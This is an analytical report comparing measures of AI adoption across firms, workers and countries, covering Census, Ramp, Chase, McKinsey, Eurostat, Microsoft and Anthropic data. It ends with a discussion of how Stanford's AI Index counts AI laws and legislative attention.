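Firms' plans predict adoption less reliably for single industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services expected their adoption rates to rise by about three percentage points in six months, but TechInformed reports that both sectors grew more than that. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of sector rates at one to three percentage points, so a planned rise of three points in one survey may be partly or wholly noise.

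## Payment records and surveys of managers and workers

The Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025 and 25% in autumn 2026. Other sources for the same period give figures of up to 89%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent adoption estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Some sources count firms and others count workers, but the range depends more on who is asked and how the question is worded.

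### Payment records from Ramp and Chase

Ramp (2026) reported that 55.9% of its business customers paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. According to Kharazian, the rate reached 56.8% in October. The sample includes more than 85,000 American firms, and Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the individual lines on receipts and bills.

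Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. Ramp acknowledges that they are larger than the typical firm, grow faster and tend to be "tech-forward", although software start-ups make up less than 10% of them.

Differences in firm size and industry explain little of the gap between Ramp's figure and the Census Bureau's. In September, 65.7% of Ramp's large customers paid for AI, compared with 62.5% of medium-sized ones and 50.0% of small ones. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) defines small firms as those with fewer than 25 employees. Most American firms are that small, so reweighting Ramp's rates to match the national mix would lower the total only to just over 50%. Ramp's rates are also much higher than the Census Bureau's within each industry. In the information sector, 79.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September, while the Census Bureau found 39.7%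 of firms using it in the spring. In retail, the figures were 49.9% and about 14%.

Payment records from a bank give a much lower figure. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts between 2019 and 2025. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of them had paid for an AI service at least once. The measure is cumulative, so a firm that tried a subscription in 2023 and cancelled it still counts. More than a third of the firms that paid for AI during 2025 did so only sporadically. About 12% of firms paid for generative AI that year.

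The 17.7% is close to the Census Bureau's 18% only by coincidence. More than three quarters of the firms in the Chase data have no employees, and BTOS excludes such firms. Among the Chase firms, 26.1% of those with employees had paid for AI, compared with 15.3% of those without.

The two sets of payment records show that Ramp's customers are unusually likely to pay for AI. In December 2025 alone, 46.6% of them did. JPMorganChase used a much looser definition, counting any payment over seven years, yet found that only 26.1% of small employers had paid. Chase's records may miss purchases that firms make with another bank's card, and Ramp's customers include large firms, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers were more likely to adopt AI than other firms.

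Neither company can count free AI tools or AI features built into other software. Ramp therefore argues that its figure probably underestimates adoption. This is likely true of Ramp's own customers, but the figure is probably too high as an estimate for all American firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists the gaps in coverage but still summarises the index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI.

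Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the gap between Ramp's and the Bureau's adoption rates to the Bureau's old question about "producing goods or services". The Bureau's interviews partly support this, because some firms first answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. But the broader question added only about seven percentage points to the Census rate, and in December 2025 Ramp's figure was still almost 29 points higher.

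### What executives report

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly panel of senior executives at American firms. In November 2025 it asked them which technologies on a list their firm was using. The list included text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counted as using AI if its executive ticked any item. By this measure, adoption was 78%, based on 1,032 responses.

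The Atlanta Fed recruits the executives by telephone, verifies their identities and does not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues consider this an advantage because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. They report the result as 78% of firms, but Allen explains that this figure weights firms by employment. Counting each firm in the sample equally gives 69.4%. For large language models alone, the weighted rate was 54%.

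Allen attributes much of the gap between this survey and BTOS to weighting and to the larger firms in the executives' sample. But when the Census Bureau weighted by employment, the BTOS figure rose from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The rest must come mostly from the questions and the people answering them. The executives' survey uses a checklist, which reminds them of uses they might otherwise forget, and it has no two-week limit. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI.

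The figure is lower when surveys ask about investment instead of use. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI. A firm whose staff use free chatbots may not have invested anything.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate. It surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and found that 89% worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. The figure is a global estimate, although it is often quoted beside American ones. Answers are weighted by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for uneven response rates between countries but not for the size of the organisations or the respondents' interest in AI.

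Organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion make up a tiny share of all firms but employed 36% of the respondents. They can't explain the 89% result alone, because even if all of them used AI, about 83% of the other organisations would also have to use it, leaving aside the country weights. Those other organisations can still have revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars. The respondents were also senior, and 44% of those who used AI in their own work were top executives. People who choose to answer a consultancy's questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than other managers, and two respondents from the same company could both count.

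### What workers report

The economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey define generative AI, name ChatGPT as an example and then ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report that 40.7% of employed adults aged 18 to 64 said yes in November 2025. The share rose to 43.4% in February 2026 and 45.2% in May.

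Each wave has about 5,000 respondents, including people without jobs, from an online panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for small payments. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) weights the answers to match official data on age, education, income, employment and other characteristics. The weighting can't correct the results if people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than otherwise similar people. The paper's best evidence against a large bias is that its survey's estimate of ChatGPT use closely matches that of a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

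Other surveys of workers give different figures. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's household survey found one in four workers using generative AI on the job in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work. Gallup's figure includes people who use it only occasionally over a year, and 28% used it daily or weekly.

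The survey of workers is also hard to reconcile with BTOS. The share of workers who use AI can't be higher than the share whose employer has at least one user, but the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate of 32% is well below the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI. Both figures can be right only if many people use AI at work without their firm reporting it, and the Bureau's separate questions about workers showed that this happens. The online panel may also overstate use, and the Federal Reserve's figure of 25% would fit BTOS better. BTOS also excludes government workers, which may explain some of the difference.

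### How the figures fit together

| Source and date | Result | Unit counted | Weighting | What counts as use | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase payment records, end of 2025 | 17.7% | Small firms, mostly without employees | Each firm equally | Any payment for AI since 2019 | Misses free use, but includes firms that have stopped paying |
| BTOS, late October 2026 | 25.0% | Firms with employees | To represent all such firms | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Probably low, because respondents may overlook casual use |
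| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | Workers aged 18–64 | To match the national population | Any use of generative AI for the job | Possibly high, because of the online panel |
| Ramp payment records, September 2026 | 55.9% | Ramp's customers | Each firm equally | A payment for AI that month | High for American firms in general, despite missing free use |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 78% | Firms | By employment | Any technology on a list of seven | Probably high, because of the broad list and pressure on executives |
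| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 89% | Respondents in 97 countries | By countries' GDP | Regular use in at least one function | High, because of large organisations and interested respondents |

Differences in dates also affect the comparison, though less than differences in definitions. Ramp's figure rose by more than nine percentage points between December 2025 and September 2026, so comparing a 2025 survey with Ramp's latest reading exaggerates the difference between them.

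Three of the sources show adoption growing at nearly the same rate when growth is measured by the odds of adoption, which are the number of adopters for each non-adopter. Odds are a better basis for this comparison than percentage points, because a series that starts near 20% usually grows by fewer points than one that starts near 50%. Among Ramp's customers, the odds rose from 0.78 to 1.27 in the year to September 2026, a factor of 1.6. They rose by a factor of 1.5 among workers in the year to May 2026, and by about 1.6 in BTOS in the 46 weeks to early October. McKinsey's rate rose by only one percentage point in a year, from 88% to 89%.

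### A few dollars or thousands per employee

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a shift from measuring AI adoption to measuring AI spending per employee, on the grounds that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". At the past year's pace, the adoption rate Ramp measures would not reach 100% until 2030. Spending is still worth tracking because it differs greatly between firms that all count as adopters.

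| AI spending per employee per month | July 2026, first estimate | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $15.70 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $813 | $801 |
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $9,568 | About $10,200 |

In July, the top 1% of firms spent about 650 times as much per employee as the median firm. The amounts for the top groups are group medians, so half of the top 1% spent more. Ramp later revised the July figure upward, which accounts for part of this group's apparent growth since July.

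The table covers only firms that pay for AI. In September, 44% of Ramp's customers paid nothing for AI, so the median Ramp customer spent much less than $15.70 per employee. The median American firm probably spent nothing. Among small firms in the Chase data that paid for AI in 2025, the median spend was about $30 a month for the whole business, roughly the price of one subscription.

The highest amounts don't necessarily reflect how much employees use AI. A ten-person start-up that buys $100,000 of tokens a month to run the AI app it sells would spend $10,000 per employee, even if most of those tokens served its customers. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending by Ramp's customers that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for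 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

Surveys also find that most use is light. In November 2025, 35% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. American executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty used AI for an average of 1.7 hours a week. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one in six.

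### Does AI work at weekends?

Businesses use far fewer tokens at weekends. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of Ramp customers' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, and that businesses have not built the "software factories" that many in the technology industry describe.

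Agents that ran around the clock would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Suppose that such agents account for a share *a* of all tokens, and that a share *h* of all other token use falls on Sundays:

Sunday share = 14.3% × a + h × (1 − a)

If other AI use followed the same weekly pattern as card payments, *h* would be 6.5%, and a total of 6.3% would imply no round-the-clock agents. But office work may fall more sharply at weekends than card payments, which can include travel and meals. If *h* were 2%, the agents would account for 35% of tokens. If nobody used AI in any other way on Sundays, their share would reach its maximum of 44%. Agents running evenly through the week therefore don't use most of the tokens, but they could use a third.

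Sunday use very likely grew even though its share of total use fell. For that to happen, total use had to rise by more than 56% over the same period, and total token use rose by 37% between late September and late October alone.

The evidence that people supervise the work is weaker, because unsupervised agents can also run mostly on weekdays. A programmer might start an agent on Monday morning and leave it alone until evening. An agent that answers customers without human involvement is also busiest on weekdays if most customers write then. Hourly data, or records of how long agents run between human instructions, would test this more directly.

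Changes in the sample could explain part of the decline since 2025. Ramp's token figures come from firms that use its token-management product, and Ramp warns that these firms are not representative of all AI spending on its platform. If the weekend figures use the same data, new customers with ordinary office hours would lower the Sunday share even if no existing customer changed its habits. The last quarter of the year also includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, when lower weekday use raises Sunday's share.

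### Choosing a measure

BTOS is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI because its sample represents firms of all sizes, and Allen also concludes that it is the best source. The Chase data add firms without employees, but their count is cumulative, which makes it unsuitable for measuring current use.

Allen recommends the Real-Time Population Survey for measuring the share of people who use generative AI at work. Its quarterly trend is useful, but its estimate of the share is less certain than its sample size suggests, because the Federal Reserve's figure is much lower. Allen treats the 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI at work. It is little evidence of how many of them use it.

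Ramp's records are most useful for measuring paid demand, including which suppliers are gaining customers and how unevenly firms spend. It is uncertain whether Ramp's customers show where other businesses are heading, as Ramp claims, because Kharazian finds that heavy spending has not spread much beyond technology, finance and technical services.

McKinsey's headline rate can hardly rise any further, but answers to its more detailed questions still show change at large organisations. The share of respondents who said their organisation was using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

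## Comparing AI adoption across countries

Official business surveys and usage records from technology companies rank countries very differently. About one Irish firm in five used AI in 2025, roughly half the Danish rate, but Microsoft estimates that Irish people were much more likely than Danes to use it. The surveys count firms and the usage records count people or conversations, and each method has its own distortions.

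### Official business surveys

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, tracks AI use among enterprises with at least 10 employees. Across the EU, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 19.95% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Adoption varies widely by country. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42%, Finland at 37.8%, Sweden at 35%, Bulgaria at 8.5%, Poland at 8.4% and Romania at 5.2%.

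Eurostat asks firms about a list of specific technologies, such as software that analyses text or recognises images. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms. Eurostat's list, like the checklist in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, has no two-week limit and probably produces higher rates than the BTOS question.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, based on official surveys. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform breaks the OECD data down by size, with 52% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones using AI. The OECD's earlier *AI Adoption by Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) gave rates of 40% and 11.9%. AI use has therefore grown proportionally faster among small firms, but the gap between large and small firms has widened from 28 to 35 percentage points.

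The OECD also runs an unofficial survey of small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, including Canada, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% of the surveyed firms used at least one AI-enabled application, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones in the official data. The 2,018 respondents came through online platforms, and the OECD warns that firms on these platforms are more digital than most. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to adoption in any of the 12 countries.

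### Matching American and European firm sizes

BTOS includes firms with fewer than 10 employees, which Eurostat leaves out. Most American firms are that small, so the difference could matter a great deal. The October 2026 rates by firm size allow a rough correction:

| Employees | Firms per 100 American employers | Share using AI | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 17 | 22.8% | 3.9 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 27.9% | 0.7 |
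| 100–249 | 1.5 | 33.5% | 0.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 40.7% | 0.4 |
| All with 10 or more | 22 | 24.9% | 5.5 |

The first row assumes that 17 of every 100 employers have 10 to 49 staff and that these employers use AI at the rate estimated for all firms with fewer than 50. Replacing 17 with 15 or 20 changes the result by no more than 0.3 percentage points. If this group's true adoption rate were one point higher, the result would rise by 0.8 points.

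The correction raises the American rate only slightly, from 23.3% to 24.9%, because firms with one to four employees used AI about as much as the average firm.

The corrected rate still can't be compared directly with Eurostat's, because the American figure is from October 2026 and the European one is from 2025. The EU rate rose by 6.5 points in its latest year, more than the five-point lead that a direct comparison would give the US. The closest American figure in time is the 18% from the Census Bureau's supplement of November 2025 to February 2026. Applying the same proportional correction raises it to 19.2%.

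| | All employers | 10 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| United States, winter 2025–26 | 18% | 19.2% |
| EU, 2025 | Not covered | 19.95% |
| Apparent American deficit | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |

The correction removes more than half of the gap but doesn't change the order. The US remains just below the EU average and above Italy, whose rate is 16.4% according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The wording of the survey question matters much more than firm size. The Census Bureau's broader wording added about seven points to the US rate, enough to move a country from well below the EU average to well above it.

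Comparing firms of similar size also suggests that the surveys measure different things. About 30% of medium-sized firms used AI both in the OECD data for 2025 and in the US in October 2026. Among large firms, the rate was 52% in the OECD data and 40.7% in the US, even though the US figure is more recent. Some part of a large company probably uses at least one technology on a long list, but the person who fills in the American form may not know about it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that large American firms are behind in adopting AI.

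### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × desktop access × mobile scaling factor

The first term comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. These records include visits to 19 AI services, among them ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Microsoft excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month.

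In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share their data. Where the share who agree is below the global average, Microsoft blends the country's AI usage rate with the global rate. Suppose 50% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global average is 30%, and users there agree to share data half as often as average. Microsoft then gives each rate half the weight, so the country's rate becomes 40%.

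This blending with a global average may explain an unusual pattern in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Denmark, Germany and Poland had adoption rates of 26.6%, 26.5% and 26.4% in the first half of 2025. All three rates then rose by exactly 2.1 percentage points in the next period and 2.5 in the one after. Actual adoption is unlikely to have moved so closely together in three countries, so the estimates may rely heavily on the same global average.

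For the second term, Microsoft estimates the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescales it so that the countries with the fewest devices get 0.1 and those at or above the 90th percentile get 1. The term is therefore an index of access, not the share of people with a computer.

The third term uses a country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate AI use on phones. Microsoft subtracts people who use AI on both kinds of device, assuming that people who use it on one are no more likely to use it on the other. If 20% use AI on a computer and 20% on a phone, the overlap would be 4% and the total 36%. If half of the computer users also used it on their phones, the total would be 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than they assume, which makes their estimates somewhat too high.

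Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimates. The others get a regional average, so Nigeria, Niger and ten other West African countries all have a rate of 10.1%, and the data don't show how adoption differs among them.

### Microsoft's latest rankings and the North–South gap

MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) dates Microsoft's report on the second quarter of 2026 to 21 September. The table's figures for that quarter come from the Thai news service RYT9 (2026), the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and, for the United Arab Emirates, the local newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

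| Share of people aged 15–64 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
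| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The US adoption rate rose by 1.7 points in the second quarter, but the country stayed in 21st place, which is presumably the stall in MediaPost's headline. The worldwide rate rose by 1.5 points and then by 1.0, which is about a third of a point a month in both cases. The first increase compares a half-year with a quarter, so the midpoints of the two periods are four and a half months apart, compared with three months for the second increase.

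Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South widened from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. The relative gap hardly changed, with the northern rate 1.75 times the southern rate at the start and 1.78 times at the end. In the second quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%).

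### Anthropic's index

Anthropic compares countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025), Anthropic's study drew on a million conversations from August 2025, and Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea had the highest scores.

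The gaps between rich and poor countries are much larger in Anthropic's data than in Microsoft's. Singapore's score on Anthropic's index was 17 times India's, but its rate in Microsoft's data for early 2025 was only four times India's. One reason is that Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, so someone who has 50 conversations a week counts far more than someone who has one. Claude's customers may also differ from those of other chatbots. South Korea ranked fifth on Anthropic's index when Microsoft ranked it 25th, and the United Arab Emirates ranked first in Microsoft's data but was not in Anthropic's top five.

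The score is also relative, so a country's score can fall while its use grows. If a country with 1% of the population accounts for 3% of Claude use, it scores 3. If its use then doubles while worldwide use triples, its score falls to 2.

Ranking countries by total use gives yet another order. Anthropic's January report (2026) lists the US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea as the countries that use Claude most. India ranks second in total use but far below average per person because its population is so large.

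A later Anthropic report suggests that use per person is becoming more concentrated. According to The Decoder, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in the previous report. This could reflect a growing divide in AI use generally, or only in the use of Claude, since people in other countries may be choosing cheaper rivals. The same uncertainty affects research that uses Anthropic's data. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, uses five rounds of the data to estimate how much AI saves in labour costs in different countries.

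### Blocked services, VPNs and China

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its index is a poor measure of AI use there. People in countries where a service is blocked can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN). If a provider locates users by their internet address, it counts someone in Shanghai who connects through a VPN server in Singapore as a user in Singapore.

VPN traffic distorts measured use most in small countries. Suppose a country has 400,000 real users and another 100,000 people reach the service through its VPN servers. Its measured use would be 25% too high, while the same 100,000 people would hardly affect the US figure. Microsoft's measure is probably less sensitive, because VPN users would add to both the number of AI users and the total number of Microsoft users. They could still raise the country's rate if they turn on a VPN mainly to use a chatbot.

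Microsoft publishes a figure for China, but Misra and colleagues warn that their data on China, Russia and Iran are limited. Using a three-month average, they estimated that China's rate rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025. Their main table, which uses a longer period, gives 15.4%. Microsoft put the rate at 16.4% for the first quarter of 2026, up 0.1 points from the previous half-year, the smallest rise of any economy it tracks. The 2025 paper's list of 19 services includes DeepSeek and chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China.

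An error in China's figure would also affect the world figure, because China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people. If 30% of them had used AI in early 2026 instead of 16.4%, the world rate would have been about 20% instead of 17.8%.

### What the AI Index's 53% refers to

Stanford's AI Index puts generative AI use at about 53% of the population, almost three times Microsoft's world rate of 18.8%. The Stanford figure can't plausibly apply to the whole world, because it would mean nearly three billion working-age users, compared with about one billion at Microsoft's rate.

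The 53% is also too high for rich countries as a group. The think tank ITIF (2026) cites OECD data showing that 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. The 53% is more plausible for American adults if it includes any use, at work or at home. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and counting people who use it only outside work would raise the total.

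Adoption figures depend heavily on the age range surveyed. More than 75% of students in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of people aged 55 to 75. The OECD found gaps of about 21 percentage points by education and by income, but only 4.2 points between men and women.

Microsoft's figures look low compared with the surveys. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers reported using it. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so those workers alone would make up about 29% of the age group, before counting students or people who use AI only outside work. The online survey may overstate use, as the Federal Reserve's lower figure for workers suggests, but Microsoft's method could also miss people who use AI mainly on their phones.

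### Firms and people in the same countries

| Country | Firms using AI, 2025 | People using generative AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% | 28.7% |
| Finland | 37.8% | 27.3% |
| Sweden | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Ireland | Just over 20% | 44.6% |
| Italy | 16.4% | 27.8% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 28.5% |
| Romania | 5.2% | 16.2% |

The Irish business figure comes from Waterford News & Star's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025*, the other business figures from Eurostat, and the personal use figures from Microsoft. Finland and Bulgaria have the same rate of personal use, but Finnish firms are more than four times as likely to use AI. The rankings for business and personal use agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. The correlation may be lower across Europe as a whole, because most of these countries are at the top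 or bottom of Eurostat's ranking.

Some of the disagreement is real, because an Irish office worker can use a chatbot at home, or work for a multinational that employs many people but counts as a single firm. Some of it probably comes from Microsoft's blending, which would make European countries look more alike than they are. Eurostat's common survey is better for comparing European businesses, while Microsoft's data are more useful for tracking changes over time in a country with good coverage.

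### Income, internet access, language and skills

Richer countries use more AI. Misra and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and Microsoft's measure of AI use, although the US and Denmark use less than their income would predict. Part of the correlation comes from Microsoft's method, which multiplies each country's rate by an index of access to computers, and people in richer countries own more computers.

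Anthropic, whose index doesn't include computer ownership, also reports that GDP per person explains differences in use well. The January 2026 blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* disputes this. It also argues that the data don't support a Financial Times headline about rich countries' greater use deepening inequality.

Internet access accounts for much of the divide between North and South. In 2024, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South had access. Dividing the rates of AI use in early 2026 by these shares gives rates of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South. The northern rate is 1.3 times the southern one after this adjustment, down from 1.8 times before it.

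Misra and colleagues report that in the 15 economies with the least internet access, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% in other countries. They conclude that the main barrier there is access, not lack of demand. But they acknowledge that new internet users may adopt AI more slowly, because people who already have internet access in a poor country are likely to be richer and better educated than those who don't.

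Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. The paper's appendix implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, more than the 46% in Norway. The Burundi figure comes from dividing a regional average for East Africa by Burundi's very low rate of internet access. Burundi isn't one of the 15 economies in the comparison, but the same problem could affect their figures to a lesser degree.

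Microsoft attributes the rapid growth in AI use in Asia mainly to better support for local languages. On the MMLU test in Japanese, the score of OpenAI's models rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, which cut the gap with English from 20 points to nine. GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, where ChatGPT use surged after the release of GPT-5.

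Better performance in the local language explains growth in AI use less well outside Japan. Models also improved in French and German, but the share of people using AI rose by only 17% in France and Germany, compared with 19% in the US, where most people already used AI in English. Language improvements may matter most where earlier models performed badly. Japan's national AI policies also took effect during the same period, so timing alone can't show how much of the growth there came from the policies and how much from better models.

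*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) finds that, across 15 OECD countries, larger firms use AI and other advanced technologies more than smaller firms do, and that differences in industry don't explain the gap. Education, computing skills and a firm's existing digital tools are important for adoption.

Industry mix can explain only a small part of the largest national gaps in AI adoption. Across the OECD, 57.3% of information and communication firms used AI in 2025, compared with 19.1% of manufacturers. If 20 of every 100 firms in a country moved from manufacturing to information and communication and adopted AI at that sector's rate, the national rate would rise by 7.6 percentage points. Even this extreme shift would close only about a fifth of the 37-point gap between Romania and Denmark.

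## Counting AI laws, bills and national strategies

Published counts of the AI laws that US states enacted in 2025 range from 20 to 159, mainly because compilers define an AI law differently. The best-known counts come from Stanford's AI Index, which changed its method for national laws in 2026, so its latest national figures don't continue the earlier series.

### How the AI Index counts national laws

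For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched the websites of the national legislatures of 114 countries, and those of the legislatures of Hong Kong and Macao, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. Each enacted law containing the phrase counted once, however little of it concerned AI. Stanford left out repealed laws. If an amendment added AI to an older law, the law usually counted in the year of the amendment. By this method, 39 countries passed 204 AI laws between 2016 and 2024, including 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024.

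Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers only the G20, a group of large economies, and takes its data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The appendix by Stanford HAI describes four steps:

1. An AI agent visits a fixed list of legislative websites, searches each in its own language for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and collects pages that look like legislation.
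2. Google's Gemini model reads each text, rates its relevance to AI and identifies the type of document, such as a law, a regulation or an executive order. Texts below a set relevance threshold drop out.
3. A second pass records the sectors and AI systems that the law covers, its status (proposed or enacted) and its official number, which helps to remove duplicates.
4. A last pass copies out the passages that support the classification.

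Stanford's team then checks every law by hand, which can remove laws that don't belong but can't find ones the search missed. The old rule was crude but anyone could repeat it, while the new one uses a model to assess relevance, and its results may change when Google updates the model.

| Country | 2025 edition (2016–24) | 2026 edition (2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
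| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The 2026 edition covers an extra year, yet five of these nine totals are lower. Russia dropped from joint second place to joint seventh, probably because the new method discards laws that mention AI only in passing. Japan's total rose by six, and its AI promotion act of 2025 accounts for only one, so the new method also counts laws that the old one missed or excluded. The new edition omits Portugal, Belgium and Spain, which ranked in the top six in the 2025 edition, because they are not G20 members.

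Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) charts the series for 116 places. In 2026, Our World in Data put the G20 series at the same web address under almost the same title, so readers can easily overlook the break between the two.

The new data also provide little evidence that national legislatures are passing AI laws faster. The G20 countries passed 96 AI laws from 2016 to 2025, with none in the first year and 11 in the last. They averaged 10.6 a year in the eight years between, so 2025 was close to average. Unless they were already passing laws at that rate in 2017, they must have passed more in at least one later year than they did in 2025. Stanford HAI's summary that legislative activity "continued to grow at every level" doesn't fit this series well.

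### Bills, mentions, hearings and regulations

In the 2025 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that members of the US Congress proposed 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, and that Congress passed four in 2024.

The same edition counted mentions of AI by searching the published proceedings of 75 legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. A session counted once, no matter how often speakers used the phrase. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. This total depends on how often each legislature meets and how much it publishes. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and does not release full proceedings, so Stanford searched only the premier's annual work report. China could add at most one mention a year, while a parliament that published minutes for 150 sessions could add up to 150.

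The 2026 policy chapter no longer includes data on mentions. Stanford HAI instead measures attention by counting witnesses at congressional hearings mainly about AI. There were five in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The headline figure of twentyfold growth is correct, but nearly all of the growth came in 2023, and the number was lower in 2025.

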